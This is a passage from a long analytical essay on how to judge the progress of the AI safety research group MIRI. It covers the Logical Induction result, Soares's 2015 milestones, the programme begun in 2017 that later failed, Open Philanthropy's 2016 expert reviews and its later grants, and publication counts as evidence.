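Still, judging progress without milestones stated in advance was worse. When another user asked how MIRI measured its own success, Soares included the amount of progress on core technical problems but called it "a very fuzzy metric". He said MIRI therefore also tracked things it could count, such as papers and workshop attendance.

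### Logical induction

The first serious candidate came in September 2016, when *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution to the first problem, logical uncertainty. Soares was one of the paper's five authors.

Ordinary probability theory covers uncertainty about a coin toss, but not uncertainty about what follows from things the reasoner already knows. Under its laws, if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not worked out the digit would sensibly put the probability at about 10%, but the theory cannot explain why that is reasonable or how further thought should change it.

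Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the claim a 50% probability and will buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems one by one.

A trader is a strategy for making money from the reasoner's mistakes. A computer must be able to work out the strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

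For example, suppose that no efficient method can predict the digits of π, and that a reasoner prices each claim of the form "the $n$th digit is a 7" at 5 cents for large $n$. A trader who buys 1,000 shares in these claims pays $50 and collects about $100, because about one digit in ten is a 7, and can repeat the trade indefinitely. If the price is 20 cents, a trader can sell 1,000 shares for $200 and pay out about $100. The prices have to settle near 10 cents to remove both opportunities, so a logical inductor eventually gives the sensible answer even though nobody told it how often each digit occurs.

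*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument. If an efficient method can identify a pattern in logic that the prices do not reflect, a clever trader can use the pattern to exploit the market. A logical inductor must therefore learn every such pattern.

The remaining step was to show that a computer can find such prices. Each day, the algorithm takes into account more traders from a list of all the efficient ones. It caps what each can lose and combines their orders into those of a single firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the firm's orders have to change smoothly with the price. If the firm wants to buy a share, raising the price will either stop the buying or reach $1, where buying can no longer bring a profit. The firm's daily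 gains shrink so fast that their total never exceeds a fixed amount.

Many other properties follow from the criterion. A logical inductor's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns what its current beliefs are without running into paradoxes of self-reference, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones.

The method isn't practical, as its authors acknowledged. It uses its resources inefficiently and has no way of choosing what to compute next. Its guarantees hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. A sequence of prices that meets the criterion would still meet it if the first million days were replaced with nonsense. A user who stopped the algorithm after any realistic time would have no assurance about the price of any particular claim.

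These faults don't matter under Soares's standard, which required only an asymptotic algorithm, but they are relevant to Dewey's doubt about whether theories like this will ever help with a real AI system. Logical induction showed that MIRI could solve a problem it had named, but the milestone was not meant to test whether solving that problem would make anyone safer.

### Who should do the counting

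In October 2016, during a MIRI fundraiser, a user asked how the organisation now defined success. Soares replied that logical induction was serious progress on two, "maybe three", of the five problems. He took this as a good sign and left MIRI's research priorities largely unchanged.

He did not say in that answer which problems he meant. One is clearly logical uncertainty. The second is probably the problem of smarter reasoners, because a logical inductor learns to trust its own later beliefs, which it reaches after more thinking. But "serious progress" is a looser phrase than "a satisfactory asymptotic algorithm", and under the stricter wording the safest count is one. One was enough for partial success, but a donor who heard "two, maybe three" out of five could easily have thought that MIRI was about halfway to the full target.

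Soares was well placed to understand the result, but he was badly placed to judge it because he had chosen the problems, had co-written the paper, and was raising money for the organisation. He doesn't seem to have overstated his case on purpose. Writing as So8res in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, he said it was hard to judge how close MIRI was to closing the basic gaps, since mathematical insight is so hard to predict. He also said the result had raised his confidence in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and in its approach to big, vague problems.

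Someone else could have counted more progress or less. In 2015 MIRI's researchers had built another version of AIXI using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Later work showed that a computer can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, given unlimited time. A generous scorer might count this work as progress on the third problem, induction from inside an environment, but Soares credited only logical induction in his answer. A strict scorer might refuse to count any progress until researchers could also say how long a method would take to give good answers.

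Even experts find it hard to judge whether a solution is satisfactory. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that a major obstacle in their subject is that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers usually list the properties that good reasoning ought to have and see how many a method achieves. Many of the properties listed in *Logical Induction* came from people with no connection to MIRI. The demand for approximate consistency goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, and the demand that beliefs follow observed frequencies at least to Leonard Savage in 1967. An outsider could therefore check the result against something independent. Even so, Garrabrant and colleagues compiled the list themselves, in the same paper that announced the result.

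Any competent logician can check the proofs, but people who have worked on logical uncertainty should judge whether an algorithm is satisfactory, preferably including some who said beforehand that they doubted anyone would solve the problem. A group could appoint these judges when it sets the milestone, before anyone knows whether the result will be favourable. An outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy did later praise logical induction, which is better evidence than Soares's own count.

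In the 2016 session, a reader with only college mathematics asked how to evaluate MIRI's work, and MIRI's staff suggested a less formal approach. In one reply, MIRI distinguished the choice of problems from progress on them and advised the reader to gather many independent pieces of indirect evidence. To its credit, it included unfavourable evidence, such as the fact that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed its work on decision theory to any significant extent. At that point, the second of the five problems had neither a result that Soares had clearly counted nor much outside recognition.

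### The programme that began in 2017

Another user in the 2016 session asked what would make MIRI's staff give up on the organisation. Soares said that he could lose confidence if academia and industry turned out to be willing to do the important research anyway, or if he learned that MIRI's research path was doomed and that its staff could not usefully redirect their skills. Neither condition had a date or a test, unlike the 2015 milestone. But MIRI was already moving some of its effort elsewhere, as half of its research team had started on a machine learning agenda that year.

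MIRI then made a larger change. It had mainly worked on agent foundations, but MIRI (2024) describes its main focus from 2017 to 2020 as a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions. According to MIRI (2020), this work included a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and for parts of cognition that people could easily understand. Soares was most excited by the attempt to find a practical basis for building AI that people could align, one that did not depend on gradient descent, the process that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce their errors.

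MIRI kept most of this work private by default and does not seem to have published a milestone for it, so outsiders had to rely on MIRI's own general descriptions. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress", but also disappointment at the concrete results so far. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. A donor could not have told from the 2019 report alone how close the programme was to ending, and perhaps MIRI's leaders couldn't either.

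Soares did not know why the project had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have carried the work out badly, that the problem might be too hard, or that the underlying theory might be wrong. He and his colleagues had lost hope partly because the work was going slowly. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began exploring something else.

The statement was unusually frank for an organisation that expected to spend a little over $7.4 million that year. Soares was writing about the programme that MIRI had begun in 2017, not agent foundations. One reader took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, but an employee replied that the cuts applied to the newer programme and that the older research was continuing.

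In 2021 and 2022 MIRI continued its agent foundations research on a modest scale, keeping the team the same size, while its leaders looked for better plans and wrote up their views. In 2023 they turned to policy and communications. MIRI explained that it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that policymakers and the public had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. It planned to keep doing research, but expected it to be a lower priority. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term and wanted it to remain a substantial focus.

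### What this leaves open about the 2015 target

Soares's five-year period ended in June 2020. MIRI's update six months later did not mention naturalized AIXI, and no one appears to have claimed to have met the full target. Logical induction had probably met the standard for partial success, but it was no longer new by then, and it covered one problem clearly and perhaps one or two others.

Two pieces of work in the 2020 update, which MIRI called its most interesting public work of the year, might have added to the count. Scott Garrabrant, the main inventor of logical induction, had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true environment may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. An agent smaller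 than its world is usually in that position, so the theory is directly relevant to the third problem. MIRI described both as promising frameworks but did not score them against Soares's list. An outside mathematician could still do so, but would have five years of hindsight and no agreed meaning for "satisfactory".

A missed milestone would also be hard to interpret. MIRI moved its main effort to other work less than two years into the five-year period, so any problems still open in 2020 may have been too hard or may have had too few people working on them. A milestone tests a research programme only while the group keeps working on that programme. A donor can reasonably conclude that MIRI's researchers were able to solve at least one difficult problem they had named in advance, but can't tell from the record whether the same people could have completed the theory.

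Soares had promised to change course if there was no concrete progress, but logical induction was concrete progress. MIRI then changed course anyway, so a reader who knows only about the promise and the later change could mistake the change for an admission that MIRI had missed its 2015 target. MIRI's later complaint that alignment research had made little progress is not such an admission either, because a group can meet its own milestone and still be too slow to prevent a disaster.

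### The questions from the 2025 fundraiser

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and their costs. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify each one exhaustively. The employee added that donors who preferred to buy a clearly specified product should give less of their money to MIRI.

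The reader then asked which projects had been great successes, and how MIRI knew that they had achieved their goals and that those goals were valuable. The reader also asked which failures had been justifiable, given what MIRI knew at the time. These questions are close to the ones Soares had recommended in 2016, but applied to finished work.

The employee replied with what they said was a personal opinion, not MIRI's position. They thought agent foundations had been a clear success for its time. The team had produced a lot of good research, they said, and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency elsewhere in AI. They were equally positive about MIRI's recent book. They called a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had resulted in essentially nothing. Those dates do not match the programme MIRI had already declared a failure in December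 2020, so the employee may have been describing a later project or misremembering.

The answers include little about how anyone knew. The case for agent foundations was that other people had taken up its ideas. That shows influence, but the employee did not compare the work with the target Soares had set for it. The reader's question about whether the goals were valuable got no direct answer. The employee also thought that MIRI's staff were usually about right when they estimated a project's chance of success. Outsiders could test this claim if MIRI published its estimates before each project began. If it gave ten projects a 20% chance each, about two should succeed. Without such a record, the claim depends on memory, and people easily remember having been unsure about a project that failed.

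### When a failed attempt counts as progress

The employee's remark about the right bet could still be true, because a sensible project can fail. Sometimes the failure is useful, and machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains how in his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He treats a research project as a set of steps that may or may not work. Researchers who begin with the easiest steps can spend months on them before discovering that a harder step is impossible, so Steinhardt advises them to choose the work that reduces their uncertainty fastest.

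Suppose the lie detector needs two steps, and the project fails if either does. Building a large dataset will take six months and has a 95% chance of success. Finding a signal inside the model that separates true statements from false ones, on questions unlike those in training, will take two months and has a 30% chance. A group that starts with the dataset expects to spend $6+0.95\times2=7.9$ months before it either finishes or gives up. If it starts with the signal, it expects to spend $2+0.3\times6=3.8$ months. The chance of ending up with a detector is 28.5% either way. In general, for two steps with durations $t_1$ and $t_2$ and chances of success $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first should come first when

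$$\frac{1-p_1}{t_1}>\frac{1-p_2}{t_2}$$

In words, the researchers should begin with the step that has the higher chance of failure per month of work.

Judging by simple milestones can therefore favour the worse order. A group that follows the better order will fail after two months in 70% of cases, having learned only that one approach does not work. A group that follows the worse order will almost certainly have a good dataset after six months. If the milestone is "something finished by the summer", the second group passes and the first usually fails. A good milestone has to give credit for settling a question, even when the answer is no.

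Some of MIRI's failed mathematical ideas were still useful. In the 2015 session Soares described how Stuart Armstrong had proposed a formal definition of an agent that would be indifferent between certain outcomes. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, then found a way to blackmail such an agent. Soares thought feedback could hardly be more concrete than a proof that an idea does not work. Another example came before logical induction, when MIRI's researchers showed that two of its earlier frameworks, each of which captured part of good reasoning, were incompatible. One made beliefs respect logical relationships such as "these two claims cannot both be true", and the other learned from statistical patterns. Soares counted the incompatibility result among MIRI's most important of 2015. Logical induction then achieved both aims with a different construction.

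In both cases the researchers could say exactly what had failed and what they should no longer try. MIRI's 2017 programme is harder to defend this way, at least from public evidence. After more than three years, Soares could not say whether the execution, the problem or the theory was at fault, and each would have called for a different next step. For example, a better team should try again if MIRI had done the work badly, but not if the theory was wrong. MIRI's leaders did learn from the failure that they should stop, and its staff may have learned much more in private. But other researchers learned very little about which approaches to avoid, because most of the work was never published.

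Steinhardt wrote his advice for people managing their own research, who gain nothing by fooling themselves about what they have learned. An organisation seeking funding has more reason to call every disappointing result informative. It can also continue with an approach that won't work by treating each failed version as a reason to try the next. After three failures, the lie-detector group might truthfully say that it has ruled out three designs, without saying how many remain or whether all three failed for the same reason.

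A different excuse is that conceptual progress comes suddenly. One reader made this case in response to MIRI's 2024 announcement, arguing that physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein, and that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment. MIRI's own history gives the argument some support, since Garrabrant thought of logical induction on his walk to work. The argument is a good reason not to abandon a theoretical programme after a year without results. But a group that had made no progress could make the same argument, and the reader's examples, Einstein, Newton and Darwin, are all people who succeeded.

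A group can protect itself from these excuses by stating, when it sets the milestone, what a failure would rule out. The lie-detector group might write that if its first three designs do no better than chance on the physics problems, it will stop looking for a single signal of truthfulness inside the model. It should also give the reason, so that another group can tell whether a fourth design would be different. If the lie-detector group builds the fourth design anyway, a donor can ask what has changed.

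## Progress judged by expert reviewers

Most donors cannot judge whether a group has met its milestone, but they can ask experts, as Wiblin proposed. Open Philanthropy tried this in 2016, when deciding how much to give MIRI. It published many of the reviews, and Soares had written down beforehand what he expected the reviewers to think, so the exercise can also be used to test how much expert judgement reveals about a safety group.

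### How the review worked

MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all in highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether the extra researchers it would fund were likely to be useful. It also wanted to avoid papers that Paul Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of the advisers judging the results.

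The other three technical advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. (Olah and Amodei later helped found the AI company Anthropic.) Two of the four advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student), with no more than two reviewing any one paper. Meanwhile, Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the agenda's relevance. The advisers and the people deciding on the grant then met for a day to compare impressions.

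The fifth result was logical induction, which Soares would soon present as his main evidence of progress. MIRI had not written it up yet and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so Dewey and Christiano heard about it in person and the outside reviewers never saw it.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the two kinds of reviewer different questions. He asked the outsiders whether the results were new and well argued, how hard they would be for someone else to get, and whether they improved understanding of how to reason with limited time. He did not ask them about AI risk. He asked the advisers how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of whether the agenda was any good, so an adviser who thought MIRI had chosen the wrong target could still report progress toward it. He then asked them how useful more work of this kind would be in addressing AI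 risk.

### What the reviewers thought of the work

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In discussion, the advisers compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and they thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

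That comparison became the best-known line of the review, and it is easy to misuse. It covers only five results, which MIRI had picked partly to show what its newer staff could do, so a donor can't divide MIRI's budget by it to get the price of a year of research. Open Philanthropy didn't review any other safety group's papers in the same way, so nobody knows how many student-years a well-regarded university laboratory would have scored.

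The detailed reviews are more informative. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five reviews by outsiders and four by advisers. The paper that did best was by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who worked with HOL, a formal logic that computers can use to check proofs. They considered a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is acceptable, where each new version must be able to do the same for the next. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of this general kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot use its own logic to certify everything that a successor with the same logic will prove. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of $n$ levels, each making slightly stronger assumptions than the one below. A program at level $n$ can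 check a successor at level $n-1$, and so on down.

The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the result an important milestone. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on any self-updating program. Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit, though one thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Neither was excited about it as safety research. One rated it about as promising as other safety proposals. The other rated it less promising than usual because they expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. If Open Philanthropy had asked for a single overall score, that score would have hidden this difference between quality and relevance.

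Reviewers can check a proof more reliably than they can judge how hard it was to find. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. Its method eventually predicts as well as the best forecaster available to it, provided that one of those forecasters is optimal. One outside reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the result in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive it in "a day or two". They also disagreed about the prose and earlier research. The second reviewer knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the first cited a 2013 paper whose main theorem already allowed for them. With so few reviewers for each paper, a group's rating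 can depend heavily on who they are, as ratings can at academic conferences.

Still, both reviewers thought the result added little. The first found gaps in the central proof and wrote that its validity "cannot be established" as it stood, but suspected that the authors could repair it with considerable effort. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and reported that Taylor had posted clarifications confirming two of the disputed steps. A technical reviewer can give this kind of help without sharing any of MIRI's views about AI.

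But even the assessment of a technical point can depend on the research target. An outside reviewer of a third paper, *Inductive Coherence*, objected that its method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims ran in doubly exponential time, meaning that the time needed grows like $2^{2^n}$ and soon becomes impractical. Soares agreed about the running time but thought it was good news. AIXI and similar theories cannot run at all, so he took "doubly exponential" mainly to mean that a computer could run the method in principle. The reviewer wanted something that would help a real decision maker, whereas Soares was content to ignore speed, as he was with naturalized AIXI.

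### Why relevance was harder to judge

The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial, though some thought solving them could be beneficial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks. Like Dewey's later figures, that judgement depends on a forecast about AI, which the advisers could not get from MIRI's proofs.

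Soares thought the disagreement was mostly about two such forecasts. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. The advisers had relevant expertise on both questions, particularly the second, but nobody had a track record of answering them correctly.

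Several advisers said they were unsure of their judgments. The one who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result. Another wrote that anyone who thought the case against MIRI's work on self-reference was clear-cut had probably not engaged seriously with the argument for it. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. This might be because he understood something the others had missed, or because he had liked the subject from the start and so stayed with it.

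### The size of the grant

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Its staff felt they could argue for any figure between nothing and that amount. They settled on $500,000 for one year and said there was a strong chance they would renew the grant.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the five papers. MIRI had been writing about how to give an AI system the right values since at least 2001, when very few others were, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also helped other useful researchers and projects get started. Its staff had spent far more time on the review than charities usually do, and Open Philanthropy thought it should pay them something for that. But Open Philanthropy also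 worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

The $500,000 therefore reflected a judgement of the whole organisation. It was close to what Open Philanthropy expected to give good academic groups, but the funder said it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. It had also chosen the figure partly to signal its attitude to MIRI, and other donors may have noticed the signal. With four days left in MIRI's fundraiser that autumn, Soares reported that it had raised about $384,000, perhaps 35 to 60% of what he would have expected. He did not know why, but the criticism might have put donors off, or they might have assumed that Open Philanthropy would now pay for everything.

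### What Soares had predicted

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews and to say which results ought to count as informative. Soares gave probabilities for each paper, using the ratings "bad", "meh" and "good", and warned that he had not thought about them very hard. For the outside reviewers he wrote:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
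| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable review |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviewers, both critical |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish |

He correctly predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed, but he was too pessimistic in expecting most reviewers not to understand the HOL paper. He had also said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, which was too optimistic about the mathematics. Four papers are too few to judge his probabilities.

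One of his more specific predictions was that reviewers would probably complain that the asymptotic paper ignored standard simplifications from online learning, the branch of machine learning it borrowed from, and they did. One asked why the paper had not used the simplest algorithm in the field, which combines forecasters by giving more weight to those with good records. Soares answered that this algorithm fails on an example the paper constructs for that purpose. Someone who thought MIRI did not know the literature would have predicted the same complaint, so the successful prediction doesn't favour either side. A mathematician could check whether the objection was right by working through the example.

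Yudkowsky, also writing before the reviews, went further and said he expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores. He thought a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would look at one and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He said that when MIRI's solutions looked hard, it was because its researchers were still confused about the subject. By this standard the HOL paper, the one that impressed its outside reviewer, was the less promising kind of work. Important ideas may often look obvious afterwards, as Yudkowsky suggests, but unimportant ones do too, and an evaluator who accepts his standard still needs a way to tell them apart.

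### Lewis's objection

In October 2016, people argued over what the review had shown on the Effective Altruism Forum, under MIRI's fundraising appeal, *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*. Gregory Lewis, a forum member who had been disappointed for years by MIRI's lack of concrete achievements, thought its staff were playing down a very unfavourable report. He could accept that MIRI might have chosen an unpopular target, because nobody knew which approach would work and variety was useful. He was more worried that experts had found the research itself unimpressive, though he thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, given how few papers the reviewers had seen.

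Soares replied that the proofs in two of the papers were indeed easy. The one in the asymptotic paper had taken less than a week. He was impressed instead by how Garrabrant had come to need them, by working out which two abilities AIXI lacked and then noticing that the obvious ways of getting them were incompatible. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard the two proofs were to write once someone had asked for them, because the difficulty of reaching an insight is much harder to judge afterwards.

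This is a reasonable account of what happened to the two papers. MIRI had thought of them as one result, but different outsiders reviewed each of them alone. The account is less convincing as a general claim about what reviewers can see. The adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* noticed from a MIRI blog post that the two approaches were hard to reconcile, called this "perhaps more interesting" than the paper, and could imagine it leading to something more exciting. It led to logical induction, which reconciled the two approaches. So at least one reviewer who was not excited by the work recognised the insight but gave it less weight than Soares did.

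Lewis thought "MIRI not doing that much good research" explained the reviews better than a failure to communicate. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on its agenda. He saw little chance that MIRI would persuade the wider AI community if it could not convince someone like Dewey. He also wondered why MIRI had not sent its best papers by academic standards, given that donors' doubts about its technical quality were well known.

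Soares said this was partly a misunderstanding. He had warned Beckstead about the low chance of good reviews because he thought these papers provided little evidence about MIRI's technical output. Open Philanthropy took him to mean that the outsiders' reviews would provide little evidence but the advisers' reviews would still provide a lot. MIRI had also submitted a more impressive result, on agents that learn to predict each other. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not fit other criteria.

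Soares took the blame for the time wasted with Dewey. He had tried to answer questions about which specific failure each piece of research would prevent, when he should have said at once that MIRI did not choose its research that way. Halfway through, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, and Soares saw from it that he had explained many points badly. He wished he had asked Dewey to explain MIRI's ideas back to him much earlier. Any group that has to explain an unusual research target to an evaluator could do this with little effort.

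### Whether predicting a bad review makes it harmless

Soares's predictions show that MIRI did not invent its explanation after seeing the reviews. But a failing group could have made the same predictions, so a donor also needs to know how likely such reviews would be if MIRI's research were poor.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an outsider praising a MIRI paper is 8% if its research is good and 2% if it is poor. A donor who starts with a credence of 50% that the research is good, and then sees a reviewer withhold praise, should lower it slightly:

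$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{no praise})=\frac{0.92}{0.92+0.98}\approx 48\%$$

If the reviewer praises the paper, the donor's credence should rise to $0.08/(0.08+0.02)=80\%$. With these figures, Soares could consistently say that a bad review meant little but a good one would mean a lot.

He could not say that a bad review meant nothing. The donor's starting credence has to equal the average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is, so good reviews can raise it only if bad reviews can lower it. The donor starts at 50% and expects praise 5% of the time, which would raise the credence to 80%, and no praise 95% of the time, which would lower it to 48.4% ($0.95\times48.4+0.05\times80\approx50$). A group that dismisses all criticism from experts therefore can't fairly quote their praise. Small reductions also add up when several reviewers are independently unimpressed.

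MIRI's staff had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If a lack of explanation was the only obstacle, people who received one should have become more favourable. Dewey received far more explanation than any outside reviewer and remained unconvinced, so his opinion is better evidence for a donor about MIRI's claim than the opinions of the eight outside reviewers. Soares said the size of the gap had surprised him and had changed his mind about how obvious MIRI's reasoning was to good researchers. He could still say he had explained things badly, but that excuse becomes a little less plausible each time a group uses it. Christiano's view is evidence in the other direction, because he knew the subject well and was relatively optimistic.

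Another forum user could not tell whether MIRI was building a useful theory and explaining it badly, or not building anything useful. This user gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly as a hedge. They thought Open Philanthropy had been more sceptical, on the grounds that people who cannot explain the value of their work may not have much to explain. Soares accepted that a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer successes.

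### The bet and the 2017 grant

Lewis bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and it had to raise the other half elsewhere. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was two and a half times as large as the first and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had decided against giving in 2016. Lewis conceded, Shulman chose MIRI as the charity, and Lewis wrote that MIRI was evidently doing better than he had thought.

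The change was largely due to a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. Another reason was that it had made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

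Taking its technical advisers' opinions together, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, and Dewey had by then published an estimate of about a 10% chance that a mature version of it would significantly help. But the funder now had a stronger case for the narrower claim that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. That can be enough for a funder willing to back projects that will probably fail. If a project has a 5% chance of an enormous benefit, most well-informed people will correctly expect it to fail, and the funder mainly needs to know whether the 5% estimate is accurate.

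A funder who consults enough people will probably find an admirer for almost anything. In the example above, praise from one reviewer raised the donor's credence from 50% to 80%. If the donor had asked ten independent reviewers and only one had praised the work, the credence would have risen to only about 69%, because the lack of praise from each of the other nine counts slightly against MIRI. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked. It also did not name the researcher or explain what the praise was based on, so outsiders had much less to examine than in 2016.

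Lewis's bet has a similar limit. It was about whether a funder would change its mind, and the funder did so mostly because of one new opinion on logical induction, which was probably MIRI's best result and which no outsider had reviewed in 2016. Lewis had written before the grant that his doubts would probably go away if logical induction caught on. The reversal is good evidence that MIRI could do strong technical work, but weaker evidence about whether the work would ever make an AI system safer.

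### The grants of 2019 and 2020

Over the next few years, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI two more grants, both larger per year than before, but published much less reasoning for them. It recommended the first in February 2019 and later increased it to $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) explains only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the second grant, of $7,703,750, in 2020. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the money still due from the 2019 grant, it would receive $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets.

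Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers who read material from several organisations, discussed them, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Each grant was the average of the members' votes. If three members had voted to give a group $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, it would have received $3 million, an amount none of them had chosen. Averaging reduces the influence of any one person's quirks, which had mattered a good deal in 2017. But readers can't tell from the final figure whether the members thought the group was making progress or supported it for other reasons.

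Open Philanthropy acknowledged the limits of this method. It had adopted the committee partly because it struggled to understand each group's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to oversee that group properly. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. It disbanded the committee in February 2022.

By 2019 MIRI's main work was the private programme it had begun in 2017. MIRI announced its largest grant about eight months before Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. The committee may have understood the risk and thought it worth taking. The only new technical review Open Philanthropy had cited since 2016 was one researcher's opinion of logical induction, but a donor who saw the grants grow from $500,000 to $7.7 million could easily have concluded that experts were increasingly impressed by MIRI's research.

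## What papers, citations and peer review show about a safety group

Most donors cannot commission a review of a safety group, but anyone can easily count its papers, look up how often other researchers have cited them, and check which ones a peer-reviewed conference or journal accepted. The group's staff and admirers have little control over these metrics, but the metrics miss a great deal. Soares had warned Wiblin that MIRI's papers would look odd whether or not MIRI was doing well, and each metric has other faults.

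### Counting papers

Open Philanthropy's AI grants later caused another dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum. A critic argued that the funder had no effective way to decide which projects to support, and used MIRI as an example. The critic checked MIRI's publication page and found no journal article since 2015 and no paper in the proceedings of a prestigious AI conference.

Gregory Lewis, who had bet against MIRI in 2016, now partly defended it. He pointed out that computer scientists usually value conference papers more than journal articles. He had found two MIRI papers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which was top-tier in one ranking, although neither author of one paper listed MIRI as an affiliation. Part of the logical induction work had also appeared at a respectable smaller conference. The critic replied that a few papers in two or three years was still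 a poor record, and that academics with much smaller grants published more.

Lewis had once drafted a comparison of MIRI with other researchers. Very broad benchmarks, such as one based on Norwegian computer scientists, suggested about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year, and MIRI's peer-reviewed technical work seemed roughly in line with that. He offered the figure tentatively, and the draft was two years out of date.

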